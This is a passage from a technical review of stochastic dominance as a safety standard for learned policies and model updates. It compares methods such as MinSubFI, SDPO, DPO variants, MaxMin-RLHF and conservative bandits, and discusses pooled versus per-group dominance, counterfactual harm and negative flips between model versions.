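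MinSubFI trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with subdominance as the penalty. Ziebart and colleagues instead had to learn a cost function and compute the best trajectory for it, which is impractical for many realistic tasks. One version of MinSubFI also compares short stretches of behaviour, so a skilful passage in a poor demonstration still counts.

Shah and colleagues tested it on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately mediocre policy. The table gives results for the main version, which learns by interacting with the simulator. The acceptability ratio is the rate at which the learned policy beats demonstrations on every feature, divided by the rate at which a random demonstration does.

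| Task | Mean return of held-out demonstrations | Best demonstration | Mean return of MinSubFI | Acceptability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 116 | 194 | 198 | 2.64 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 268 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 | 1.63 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 | 1.93 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 | 1.44 |

MinSubFI had a higher mean return than the demonstrations on every task, but these figures suggest first-order dominance on only two. On cart-pole and half-cheetah, its mean was above the best demonstration and its returns barely varied. On the other tasks, the best demonstration scored well above MinSubFI's mean, so first-order dominance probably fails at the highest returns. On lunar lander, however, MinSubFI's returns were almost constant at 268. A constant return above the reference's mean is enough for second-order dominance, so a cautious overseer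 would have little reason to prefer the demonstrations.

The features did not always reflect the true return. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, had an acceptability ratio of 6.40 on hopper but a mean return of 601, below the demonstrations' 858. A version of MinSubFI that learned its own features had a ratio of 2.24 on lunar lander and a return of −269. The ratio also doesn't measure how often dominance holds. If one demonstration dominates another only 5% of the time, a ratio of 2 means that the policy dominates a demonstration 10% of the time.

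When trained on human demonstrations of lunar lander, the main version of MinSubFI had an average return of 193, compared with 173 for the human players. The competing methods all had negative returns. The other versions of MinSubFI also scored below the players, so its success depended on the training set-up.

### Supporting different kinds of demonstrator

Comparing each learned trajectory with every demonstration can favour a compromise that suits nobody. Suppose one driver's trip scores 2 for time and 8 for jerkiness, where lower is better, and another's scores 8 and 2. A policy that always scores 5 on both matches the drivers' average, but it doesn't dominate the demonstrations for someone who cares only about time, because half of the demonstrations scored 2 for time.

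Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, aim for dominance over the demonstrations' reward distribution under a range of reward functions. In symbols, the goal is

P(r(ξ) > z) ≥ P(r(ξ̃) > z) for every threshold z and every reward function r in the range,

where ξ is now a random trajectory from the learned policy and ξ̃ a random demonstration. The method uses optimal transport to match learned trajectories with demonstrations, and it trains on the matched pairs.

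In the driving example, a policy could produce trips with costs of (1.9, 7.9) and (7.9, 1.9) equally often. Each trip has lower costs on both features than the demonstration it resembles. Matching the trips and demonstrations this way proves that the policy dominates the demonstrations under every reward function that falls as either cost rises. Minimizing subdominance would still favour the compromise, because with both sensitivities set to 1, average subdominance is 4.35 for this policy and 4 for the compromise.

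The same research group tested a related idea with a learned policy as the reference. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) start from an initial policy and several people's rankings of its outputs. Their method, SDPO, moves probability from one output to another only if no ranker places the second below the first, so the new policy dominates the initial one for every ranker.

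In the experiment, a simulated robot moved across a plane to a goal. Both rankers preferred short paths, but only one also preferred paths that avoided certain regions. To measure dominance, the researchers drew 100 trajectories from each policy and counted how many could be paired so that a ranker preferred the new policy's trajectory.

| Method | Pairs won, ranker 1 | Pairs won, ranker 2 | Reward change, ranker 1 | Reward change, ranker 2 |
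|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | 79.0% | 36.4% | +0.84 | −0.40 |
| Self-play on preferences | 100.0% | 41.0% | +1.80 | −0.22 |
| SDPO | 100.0% | 98.8% | +0.62 | +0.44 |

(Reward changes are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward.)

SDPO was the only method that improved results for both rankers, although self-play gained more on an equal mixture of their rewards (1.77 standard deviations, against 1.09 for SDPO). The reference was a policy cloned from demonstrations not given to the learner. It was a fairly weak reference, because the policies from all three methods headed for the goal more directly than the clone did. Beating it does not show that SDPO would beat the demonstrators.

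Wu and colleagues learn a distribution of rewards from demonstrations by minimizing violations of first-order dominance. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) applies subdominance outside control tasks, using it to train classifiers on accuracy and fairness together.

### Evidence from preference fine-tuning

Studies of DPO show that the choice of reference affects training, though DPO uses the reference as an anchor and not as a standard that the model's responses must dominate. The size of its update on a preference pair is proportional to

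σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)),

where Δ is the log of how many times more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one under the learned policy, and Δ_ref is the same quantity under the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) draws attention to this dependence on the relative margin. Suppose β = 1, Δ_ref = −5 and Δ = −1. The weight is then only about 0.02, so training nearly stops on this pair although the model still prefers the rejected response. AOT's paired form has the same weakness, because it requires the learned policy's margins to dominate the reference's.

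This happens in practice. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a version of Mistral-7B that initially gave the better response a higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out pairs. Training with the common setting β = 0.1 raised the share to 49.5%, even though the learned policy had the larger log ratio on the better response in 71.8% of pairs. At β = 0.005 the share reached 70.4%, but the model's AlpacaEval 2 score was 12.36, below the 14.03 at β = 0.1 and the 16.25 at β = 0.01. The score before training was 7.57. A second model, Tulu 2, scored highest at β = 0.02 and degenerated at β = 0.005.

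Liu and colleagues also found that removing the reference did not outperform DPO with a well-chosen β. Using a stronger model as the reference helped, but only if it was similar to the model being trained. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a reference that had already been through preference training raised the best Mistral score from 16.25 to 20.25, while Llama 3 was a poor reference. With a stronger reference, the learned policy would also no longer satisfy the dominance requirement at the start of training.

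Other researchers update the reference during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes TR-DPO, which periodically moves the reference a fraction of the way towards the learned policy. Without updates, the penalty for moving away from the reference can grow until it blocks further improvement. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains on progressively harder examples and resets the reference to the latest policy after each stage, which returns the KL penalty to zero. *ATLAS* (2026) also replaces the reference in phases, to keep it close to the data that a self-improving system generates.

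*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one method, M-DPO, did better with an updated reference than with a fixed one. But *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that once the reference stops being a reliable anchor, updates may continue in a biased direction. A developer can use both, updating the reference that guides training and keeping a fixed one for the dominance test.

### References that change after deployment

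When a company uses each release as the reference for the next, small permitted violations can add up, as in training. A single mistaken approval can also lower the standard for later releases. Suppose release 1 fails in 1% of episodes and release 2 in 3%, but release 2 passes because the test has too few episodes to detect the difference. Release 3 fails in 2% of episodes and correctly passes against release 2, although it fails twice as often as release 1. Testing release 3 against release 1 as well could detect this increase, so developers have reason to keep old releases in working order.

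Logs from an old release are a poor substitute for running it again, because conditions change. Suppose a recommender system always had a return of 10 last year but would have a return of 6 today because people's tastes have shifted. A replacement that always has a return of 8 today fails against last year's log but passes against the old system run today, and the second comparison matters for choosing between them. Randomly assigning new episodes to the two systems exposes both to the same conditions.

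A side-by-side test becomes easier to pass when the deployed system deteriorates. If attackers learn to get harmful responses from it 20% of the time, up from 1%, a replacement that gives harmful responses 15% of the time can pass. The replacement may also look safer than it is, because attackers have had months to study the old system and no time to study the new one. A fixed limit on harm would keep the standard from falling, and testing the replacement with attacks designed for it would make the comparison fairer.

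The result can also reverse when conditions change again. Suppose a new delivery-routing policy returns 10 on quiet days and 3 on busy ones, while the old policy returns 8 and 5. The new policy dominates in a trial with only quiet days, but the old one dominates on busy days. The developer would have to run or simulate both policies on busy days to find this out before deployment.

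## Must dominance hold for each prompt and group, or only on the pool?

In the delivery example, the new policy dominated on quiet days and the old policy on busy ones, so the result of a trial depended on which days it included. Results can depend on the choice of prompts in the same way. Pooled dominance compares the two policies' scores over all prompts together, while conditional dominance requires the learned policy to dominate on each prompt.

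### Conditional dominance is the stronger condition

Let w(x) be the share of traffic that consists of prompt x. Write F(z|x) for the probability that the learned policy scores z or less on that prompt, and G(z|x) for the reference's probability. Under conditional dominance, F(z|x) ≤ G(z|x) for every prompt and every threshold. Multiplying by w(x) and adding up over the prompts gives

F(z) = Σ w(x)F(z|x) ≤ Σ w(x)G(z|x) = G(z),

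which is pooled dominance.

The proof assumes that both policies give each group the same weight. Suppose a new driving policy earns 9 points a minute on quiet roads and 4 on busy ones, while the old policy earns 8 and 3. The new policy is better on both kinds of road, but if it spends 90% of its time on busy roads and the old policy spends only 10% there, the new policy averages 4.5 points a minute and the old one 7.5. A developer should therefore condition on something the policy can't influence, such as the starting state of an episode or a user's first prompt.

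Pooled dominance does not imply conditional dominance. Take two equally common prompts, A and B.

| | Score on A | Score on B | Pooled scores, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 10 | 0, 10 |
| Learned policy | 10 | 1 | 1, 10 |

The learned policy dominates on the pool because its lower score is 1 instead of 0 and its higher score is the same, but its answers to prompt B are much worse.

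If B grew to 90% of traffic, the learned policy's mean would be 1.9 and the reference's would be 9. Pooled dominance fails well before that, as soon as B makes up more than half of traffic, and the reference has the higher mean once B's share passes about 53%.

If the learned policy dominates on each prompt, it also dominates on the pool however the mix of those prompts changes, since the proof works for every set of weights. Conversely, if it dominates on the pool under every possible mix, it dominates on each prompt, because one possible mix contains only that prompt. Neither condition covers prompts that were absent from the comparison.

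The stricter condition requires dominance on every prompt, so a policy that improved its answers to a million prompts but scored 0.01 lower on one other would fail. Best-of-n sampling and the exact KL-regularized optimum both meet this condition when measured by the reward they use. Pooling is easier to defend when the same people send all the prompts in stable proportions than when one group sends A and another sends B.

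### Where training methods pool

AOT sorts log ratios from different prompts together, which changes how hard training pushes on each preference pair. In the four-pair example from the section on AOT, the first pair was in the wrong order and the third had the widest gap in the right direction. With β = 1, DPO pushes about 39% harder on the first pair than on the third. The unpaired form of AOT pushes equally hard on both, because sorting matches the first pair's chosen response with the third's rejected one, and the third's chosen response with the first's rejected one.

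RAD also requires dominance only on the pool of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues define a policy's cost as the cost of a random response to a random prompt, so the quantiles in RAD's constraint are taken across all prompts. The method draws only two responses to each prompt, too few to estimate that prompt's own quantiles.

A pooled constraint on harm creates an incentive to accept more harm on one prompt in exchange for less on another. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the model can answer each one carefully, with a harm cost of 0, or bluntly, with a harm cost of 10. Compared with a careful answer, a blunt one adds 1 to the helpfulness reward on the first prompt and 5 on the second. The reference policy answers the first prompt bluntly and the second carefully.

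If the learned policy does the opposite, the average bonus for bluntness rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The pooled costs are still 0 and 10, so the policy passes a pooled dominance test on cost, even though people who send the second prompt now get the harmful answer. Safe RLHF's cap on average cost allows the same swap. Any method that applies a single penalty weight to all prompts tends to reduce harm where doing so sacrifices little helpfulness and to allow harm where it adds the most helpfulness. A conditional constraint would forbid the swap, and average reward would be 2 lower as a result.

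### Constraints on each starting state

In reinforcement learning, the constraint can account for the starting state. Zhang and Weng compute CVaR separately for each starting state and then constrain the average of these values. They call this more conservative than averaging the returns across starting states first and then taking CVaR. They are right, because averaging first lets an unusually high return from one state offset an unusually low return from another.

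However, their constraint is more lenient than CVaR on the pool. Suppose half of the starting states always lead to a return of 0 and half to a return of 10. CVaR at 50% is 0 for each state in the first half and 10 for each state in the second, so the average is 5. CVaR on the pool is 0, because the worst half of the episodes all return 0. A good result from one starting state can still make up for a bad result from another.

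To protect every starting state, a developer would need a separate limit and penalty weight for each one. This is feasible in a small grid. In a larger problem, a neural network would have to predict the distribution of returns from states it had rarely or never seen, and the constraint would be only as reliable as those predictions.

### Testing for conditional dominance

Economists have developed statistical tests for conditional dominance. Delgado and Escanciano (2013), in *Conditional Stochastic Dominance Testing*, put the cases in order of some characteristic x, such as a person's age, and keep a running total:

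D(z, x) = Σ w(x′)[F(z|x′) − G(z|x′)], summed over all x′ up to x.

Wherever the learned policy dominates, it adds zero or less to the total at every threshold, so conditional dominance holds exactly when the total never rises. In the example with prompts A and B, with a threshold of 5 and A first, the total falls to −0.5 after A and returns to 0 after B. Pooled dominance holds at this threshold because it depends only on the final value, 0, but the rise from −0.5 to 0 shows that dominance fails on B.

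With a real sample, the running total will sometimes rise by chance. Delgado and Escanciano sum the running totals, which gives a concave curve if the running total never rises. Their test statistic is based on the largest distance between the estimated curve and the lowest concave curve above it. They reweight the sample at random many times to estimate how large that distance could be by chance.

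In the paper's basic set-up, every observation includes both outcomes for the same x. This suits language models, because a developer can run both policies on the same prompt. But text has no natural order, so the developer has to describe each prompt by a number, such as its difficulty, or sort prompts into categories and apply modified versions of ordinary dominance tests. To handle several characteristics at once, the paper combines them into a single number or averages the test over many random combinations.

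In simulations with a 5% error rate, the test detected violations 63% to 97% of the time with 50 observations and at least 96% of the time with 150. The violations were large. In half of these simulations, the average gap between the two outcomes was one standard deviation of the noise.

Delgado and Escanciano also applied their method to a 1970s job-training programme that randomly assigned disadvantaged American workers to training or a control group. Their data covered 297 men who received training and 425 who did not. Earlier analysis had found that training raised earnings on average. Their test rejected the claim that it raised average earnings at every age (p = 0.028), and they attribute this to men aged 17 to 21, who did not benefit.

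The test of the whole distribution did not reject conditional dominance (p = 0.537). A lower mean at any age rules out dominance at that age, so if the first result is right, this test missed a real violation. It had to check every level of earnings as well as every age, which makes a violation harder to detect.

This weakness matters for safety because the test assumes dominance holds and looks for evidence against it, so a developer with little data would usually pass. The test can indicate a problem, but passing it does not certify the new policy.

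Another difficulty is that episodes close together in time may affect one another in deployed systems. Gonzalo and Olmo (2014), in *Conditional stochastic dominance tests in dynamic settings*, allow for such dependence. They compared US industry portfolios conditional on the state of the market and found that telecommunications dominated the other sectors for risk-averse investors.

### How many samples and how many tests

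Certifying dominance on each prompt takes far more data than certifying it on the pool. A pooled comparison with 1,000 responses from each policy needs 2,000 responses in total. Comparing the policies with the same precision on each of 500 prompts needs a million. Most of the prompts users send after deployment will not be among those 500.

If 500 tests are meant to raise an alarm and each has a 5% false alarm rate, about 25 will go off even when the two policies are identical. Lowering each test's rate to 0.01% keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real failures harder to detect.

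If the policy has to be certified on every prompt before release, the risk of a wrong approval does not build up in this way. A policy that does not dominate the reference on some prompt can be approved only if it passes the test on that prompt, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. But good policies are rarely approved either. If a good policy has a 99% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 0.7% chance of passing all 500.

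### Dominance within named groups

A practical compromise is to require dominance within a few named groups, such as medical questions, requests in a particular language or users in a particular country. Testing ten groups with 1,000 responses per group from each of the two policies takes 20,000 responses. A group that makes up 1% of traffic appears only about 1,000 times in a log of 100,000 episodes, but developers can include more of its prompts in a test.

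The guarantee then still holds if the sizes of the groups change, but it can fail if the mix within a group changes. If prompts A and B were both medical questions, the learned policy in the first example would still pass. The protection therefore depends on who chooses the groups and whether the groups separate the people or prompts that might lose from those that gain.

### Fine-tuning for the worst-off group

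Several methods for preference fine-tuning already use groups, although they protect a group's average instead of its whole distribution. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

min over π of max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g),

where D_g is the preference data from group g. The prompt includes the group's label, so the model can answer different groups differently. At each step, the algorithm draws a preference pair and increases the weight of its group by an amount that grows with the loss. It then scales the model's update by that weight.

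The learned policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every group starts with the same loss. If the worst group's loss ends below that value, every group's average loss is lower than the reference's. As with AOT, the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset.

Ramesh and colleagues tested an IPO-based version of their method with Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model had to favour each country's most popular answer over another answer picked at random. Averaged over five training runs, the method improved the worst-off group's loss and accuracy compared with ordinary IPO, and it narrowed the gap between groups. Ramesh and colleagues warn that concentrating on the worst-off group can lower average performance, and that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

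*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts users into groups by their preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and repeatedly improves the policy for the group with the lowest average reward. It does this because a single reward model follows the majority. In its experiments, changing the ratio of two simulated user groups from 1:1 to 10:1 lowered a single model's accuracy on the minority's preferences from 70% to 42% and raised its accuracy on the majority's from 67% to 72%.

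They also fine-tuned Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, on three datasets and asked GPT-4 to compare the fine-tuned models with the original from each group's point of view. The table gives the fine-tuned models' win rates for the first and second groups. The second group is the minority when the ratio is 10:1.

| Training method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
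| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

The middle row resembles the example with prompts A and B. On dataset 3, weighting the groups 10:1 gives the new model an overall win rate of 55%, so it looks better on the pool, but it wins fewer than half of the comparisons for the minority group. The evidence is modest because the evaluation used only 50 prompts, although all three datasets show the same pattern.

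Chakraborty and colleagues report only one MaxMin result per dataset, and they describe an evenly split population of users. The first row may therefore be the fairest comparison, and in that row MaxMin's advantage for the second group is only 2 to 8 points. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrinks, and that the minority's results approach the majority's only when that share reaches about 20%.

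MaxMin-RLHF also does not compare each group with the reference. If the reference gives two groups average rewards of 2 and 9, the method ranks the reference below a policy that gives both groups 3, even though the second group loses 6 points. Subtracting each group's average under the reference before taking the minimum would prevent this, much as Petrik and colleagues compared two policies in the same environment.

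Newer work has the same limits. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that standard RLHF matched preferences with 46.9% accuracy overall, 56.2% for the best-served group and 40.3% for the worst-served. Learning a separate reward for each group cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. Accuracy rose by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the two minority groups and by 7.3 for the majority. These figures imply that the majority became the worst-served group, at 63.5%, even though all three groups gained.

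*TPO* (2026) directly addresses changes in the mix after training by minimizing the worst loss over a range of possible preference labels, prompts and group sizes, but it still limits an expected loss. To protect each group's whole distribution, a developer could replace the group's loss with its dominance violation and train to reduce the largest violation.

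## Does dominance leave each user or episode better off?

A policy can dominate the reference and still leave particular people much worse off. Suppose three users get the following returns.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sorted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Learned policy | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 |

The learned policy dominates the reference policy because each of its sorted returns is 0.1 higher. But the third user's return falls from 3 to 1.1.

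The coupling theorem from the first section guarantees only that the two policies' returns can be paired so that the learned policy's return is at least as high in every pair. In this example, that pairing matches the third user's new return of 1.1 with the first user's old return of 1. Comparing each user's new return with their own old return is a different pairing, and dominance does not require that every user do at least as well under it. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three users would accept the learned policy whatever their attitude to risk, but the third user, knowing who they are, would not.

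### Bounds on the share of users who lose

A developer who can observe each user under both policies can count the users who do worse under the new one. Often this is impossible, because a patient gets one treatment and a website visitor sees one version of the page. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what such data can still show. Suppose half of users click on the old page and half click on the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users start clicking and the other half stop, and no amount of such data can show which happened.

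Let p be the success rate under the reference and q the success rate under the learned policy. The people who lose are those who would succeed under the reference and fail under the learned policy, so their share can't exceed p or 1 − q. It must also be at least p − q, since otherwise the success rate could not have dropped that far. The share therefore lies between

max(p − q, 0) and min(p, 1 − q),

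and without further information both limits are possible.

Information about users narrows the range, because the developer can compute the limits for each group and average them. The two groups in this example are the same size.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under the reference | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Success under the learned policy | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Smallest possible share who lose | 10% | 0% | 5% |
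| Largest possible share who lose | 20% | 10% | 15% |

From the overall success rates alone, the developer knows only that between 0 and 45% of users lose. With each group's success rates, the developer knows that at least 5% lose, although the overall rate went up.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with counselling from public or private providers. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The lower limit on the share of people harmed by this switch was zero until the analysis included information about the participants. After that, even the bottom of the limit's confidence interval was above zero, so some people must have missed out on a job they would otherwise have found, though the method can't identify them.

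The bounds also apply to returns of any size. If the developer has no information about users, the smallest possible share who lose is the largest amount by which the learned policy's distribution function exceeds the reference's. Cen and colleagues use this amount as their measure of dominance violation, and it is zero exactly when the learned policy dominates. So if the learned policy dominates on the pool, the developer can't tell from the two distributions of returns alone whether anyone lost. In the three-user example, the share of users who lost could be anything up to two thirds. The developer could rule out losers from the distributions alone only if the learned policy's worst return were at least as high as the reference's best.

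### Counterfactual harm

Whether those left worse off matter separately from the average is partly an ethical question. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so both dominate no treatment, and comparing outcomes can't distinguish them.

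Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died and kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10. Doctors favour the first treatment, but Kallus's limits on the share of patients harmed are 0 and 20% for both.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action for the same person in the same circumstances:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)].

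Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped, and the change in expected utility is benefit minus harm. Maximizing expected utility therefore gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit. An overseer who objects to this can subtract λ times the harm from the expected utility. In the three-user example, with the reference policy as the default, the learned policy has an average benefit of 0.73 and an average harm of 0.63. The overseer would reject it if λ were above about 0.16.

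Harm depends on what would have happened to the same person otherwise, so calculating it requires a causal model as well as outcome data. Richens and colleagues used a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to randomized trials, and found that a slightly lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. That result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

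The problem also arises when software advises a human expert. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that narrow the expert's options. It counts harm only when the expert would have been right without help, and shows that outcome data can bound the average harm under certain assumptions.

### Negative flips in model updates

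A developer can run the old and new versions of a classifier or language model on the same inputs and count those the new version handles worse. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call an input a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting settings. Both were 78.3% accurate on the ImageNet benchmark, but on 10.4% of the images only one of them was right. Replacing either with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images, even though each model weakly dominates the other on accuracy.

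A much better model can also fail on cases the old model got right. Replacing AlexNet, an early neural network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused these negative flips on 3% of images.

Language-model updates have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one case, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, each old model solved between 43 and 125 of the analyzed problems, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% in every update. On MBPP, another coding benchmark, each old model solved between 121 and 296 problems, and its successor failed 17 to 40 of those, or at least 5.7%.

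These rates are not directly comparable with those for ImageNet, because Sheng and Lu divide by the number of problems the old model solved, while Yan and colleagues divide by the total number of images. The models were also small, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

*MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates for a range of language-model updates and tasks, some above 60%. Flips were more common when the average improvement was smaller. They were especially common in summarization because the researchers scored summaries on a continuous scale, so even small changes counted as flips.

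Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the inputs the old model got right. In an ImageNet experiment by Yan and colleagues, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new model's error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many models lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but used about 16 times as many parameters.

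Protecting old answers can interfere with learning new ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) keeps a classifier's decisions on familiar classes clear-cut as developers add new classes, but warns that this may make the classifier learn the new classes less well. A stricter option is to limit the flip rate. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues first require the rate to be zero or below a fixed limit, then relax this constraint into a training penalty.

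Sheng and Lu instead looked for signals that would let a developer send risky inputs back to the old model. No signal worked best for every update. The new model's confidence best predicted flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, measures of how far the two models' probabilities differed added useful information more often.

Negative flips are harder to interpret when a model's answers are random. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 70% of the time and an update changes nothing. If we run each version once, we will see a negative flip 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Sheng and Lu avoid this by having each model always choose its most likely next token. Users of a system that samples its answers can't do this, so even an exact copy of the reference would fail a requirement that every episode improve.

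### Keeping total reward near the baseline while learning

Another form of protection limits the total loss over time. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. It has to try unfamiliar actions to find better ones, and some of those trials will go badly. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any point.

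Their main constraint is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t for every round t,

where μ(a) is the expected reward of action a, μ₀ is the expected reward of the default action, and α is the permitted loss, here 0.1. The method, Conservative UCB, keeps a budget. If the default earns 0.5 per round, the learner has to average at least 0.45, so each round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An unfamiliar action might earn nothing, so trying it could use up 0.45, or nine rounds of savings. Once the learner knows that the action earns at least 0.4, another try uses up at most 0.05. The learner tries the most promising action whenever a cautious estimate of the budget stays at or above zero, and otherwise plays the default.

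With high probability, this satisfies the constraint in every round. The constraint adds a loss proportional to 1/(αμ₀), apart from logarithmic factors. Wu, Shariff and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In simulations with α = 0.1, the average loss compared with always choosing the best action eventually came close to that of an unconstrained learner.

This guarantee is stricter than dominance in that it applies throughout learning, not only to the finished policy, but it is much weaker in other respects. It concerns expected rewards, so the learner may replace a default that always earns 0.5 with an action that earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The learner can also use the budget built up in earlier rounds to offset later losses. After 1,000 rounds of the default, the budget is 50, which is enough for 111 rounds in a row with an expected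 reward of zero. If each round is a different user, the whole loss falls on those 111 people.

The constraint also does not guarantee the total reward actually received. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that allowing for randomness in the rewards would require extra slack that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

The caution can also be excessive when the baseline's reward is uncertain. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that bounding the rewards of the new action and the baseline separately counts their shared uncertainty twice, much as in the safety tests that Petrik and colleagues criticized. In one simulated setting with varied historical data, a learner using separate bounds fell back on the baseline in 88.2% of rounds. Bounding the difference in reward reduced this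 to 19.4%, and rechecking past decisions as new data arrived reduced it to 0.5%. When the historical data came only from the baseline, the three figures were 94.1%, 91.8% and 12.1%.

### Improving each user's own lottery

A middle standard, between dominance on the pool and improvement in every episode, treats the outputs each user might receive as a lottery and requires that lottery to improve by that user's preferences. The learned policy in the three-user example fails this standard because the third user's certain return of 3 becomes a certain return of 1.1.

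Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization (SDPO), the method by Farajzadeh and colleagues from the section on reference policies, applies this standard to people who rank the same outputs differently. For every person, the new policy's expected reward must be at least as high as the initial policy's under every reward function consistent with that person's ranking. SDPO ensures this by moving probability from one output to another only if nobody ranks the second output lower.

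Suppose two people rank four outputs as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker 1 | C | A | D | B |
| Ranker 2 | D | A | C | B |

Both rankers put B last, so SDPO can move probability from B to any other output. It can't move probability from A to C, because ranker 2 prefers A to C, or from A to D, because ranker 1 prefers A to D. For each batch of sampled outputs, SDPO goes through the rankers in random order and moves probability to each ranker's favourite from the outputs that every ranker places below it. It then trains the policy towards the resulting distribution.

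The rule is sufficient for dominance but not necessary. If the initial policy produces A or B with equal chance, a policy that produces C or D with equal chance dominates it for both rankers. Ranker 1 can match C with A and D with B, while ranker 2 can match D with A and C with B. SDPO's rule can't produce this policy, because that would require moving probability out of A. Each additional ranker can only rule out more moves, and if two people rank the outputs in exactly opposite orders, the policy can't change.

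In the robot experiment described earlier, Farajzadeh and colleagues could pair almost every SDPO trajectory with an initial one that the ranker liked less. But when they paired trajectories at random, one ranker preferred SDPO's trajectory in only 69.2% of cases and the other in 72.1%. A single new trajectory was therefore often no better than a single old one, even though each ranker's lottery improved almost everywhere. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from a three-page abstract covering one simple task and two simulated rankers, with no report of variation across training runs.

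Research on fairness also judges people's lotteries by their own preferences, but often against a different baseline. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) compares each person's lottery with those of similarly qualified people, not with what the same person would have received before. A university that stopped offering job interviews to any of its students would pass this test, even though students who used to get interviews would be worse off.

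Requiring an improvement for everyone can block changes that raise the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that a single policy for different types of user should maximize the average reward across types. In one of its examples, three equally common types assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
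|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If the reference always writes medium summaries, switching to short and long ones with equal probability raises the average reward from 1 to 1.33. The expected reward doubles to 2 for types A and B, but each now gets 0 half the time, and type C always gets 0. The new policy doesn't dominate the reference for any type. SDPO would keep the medium summaries because any change would fail to dominate the reference for at least one type.

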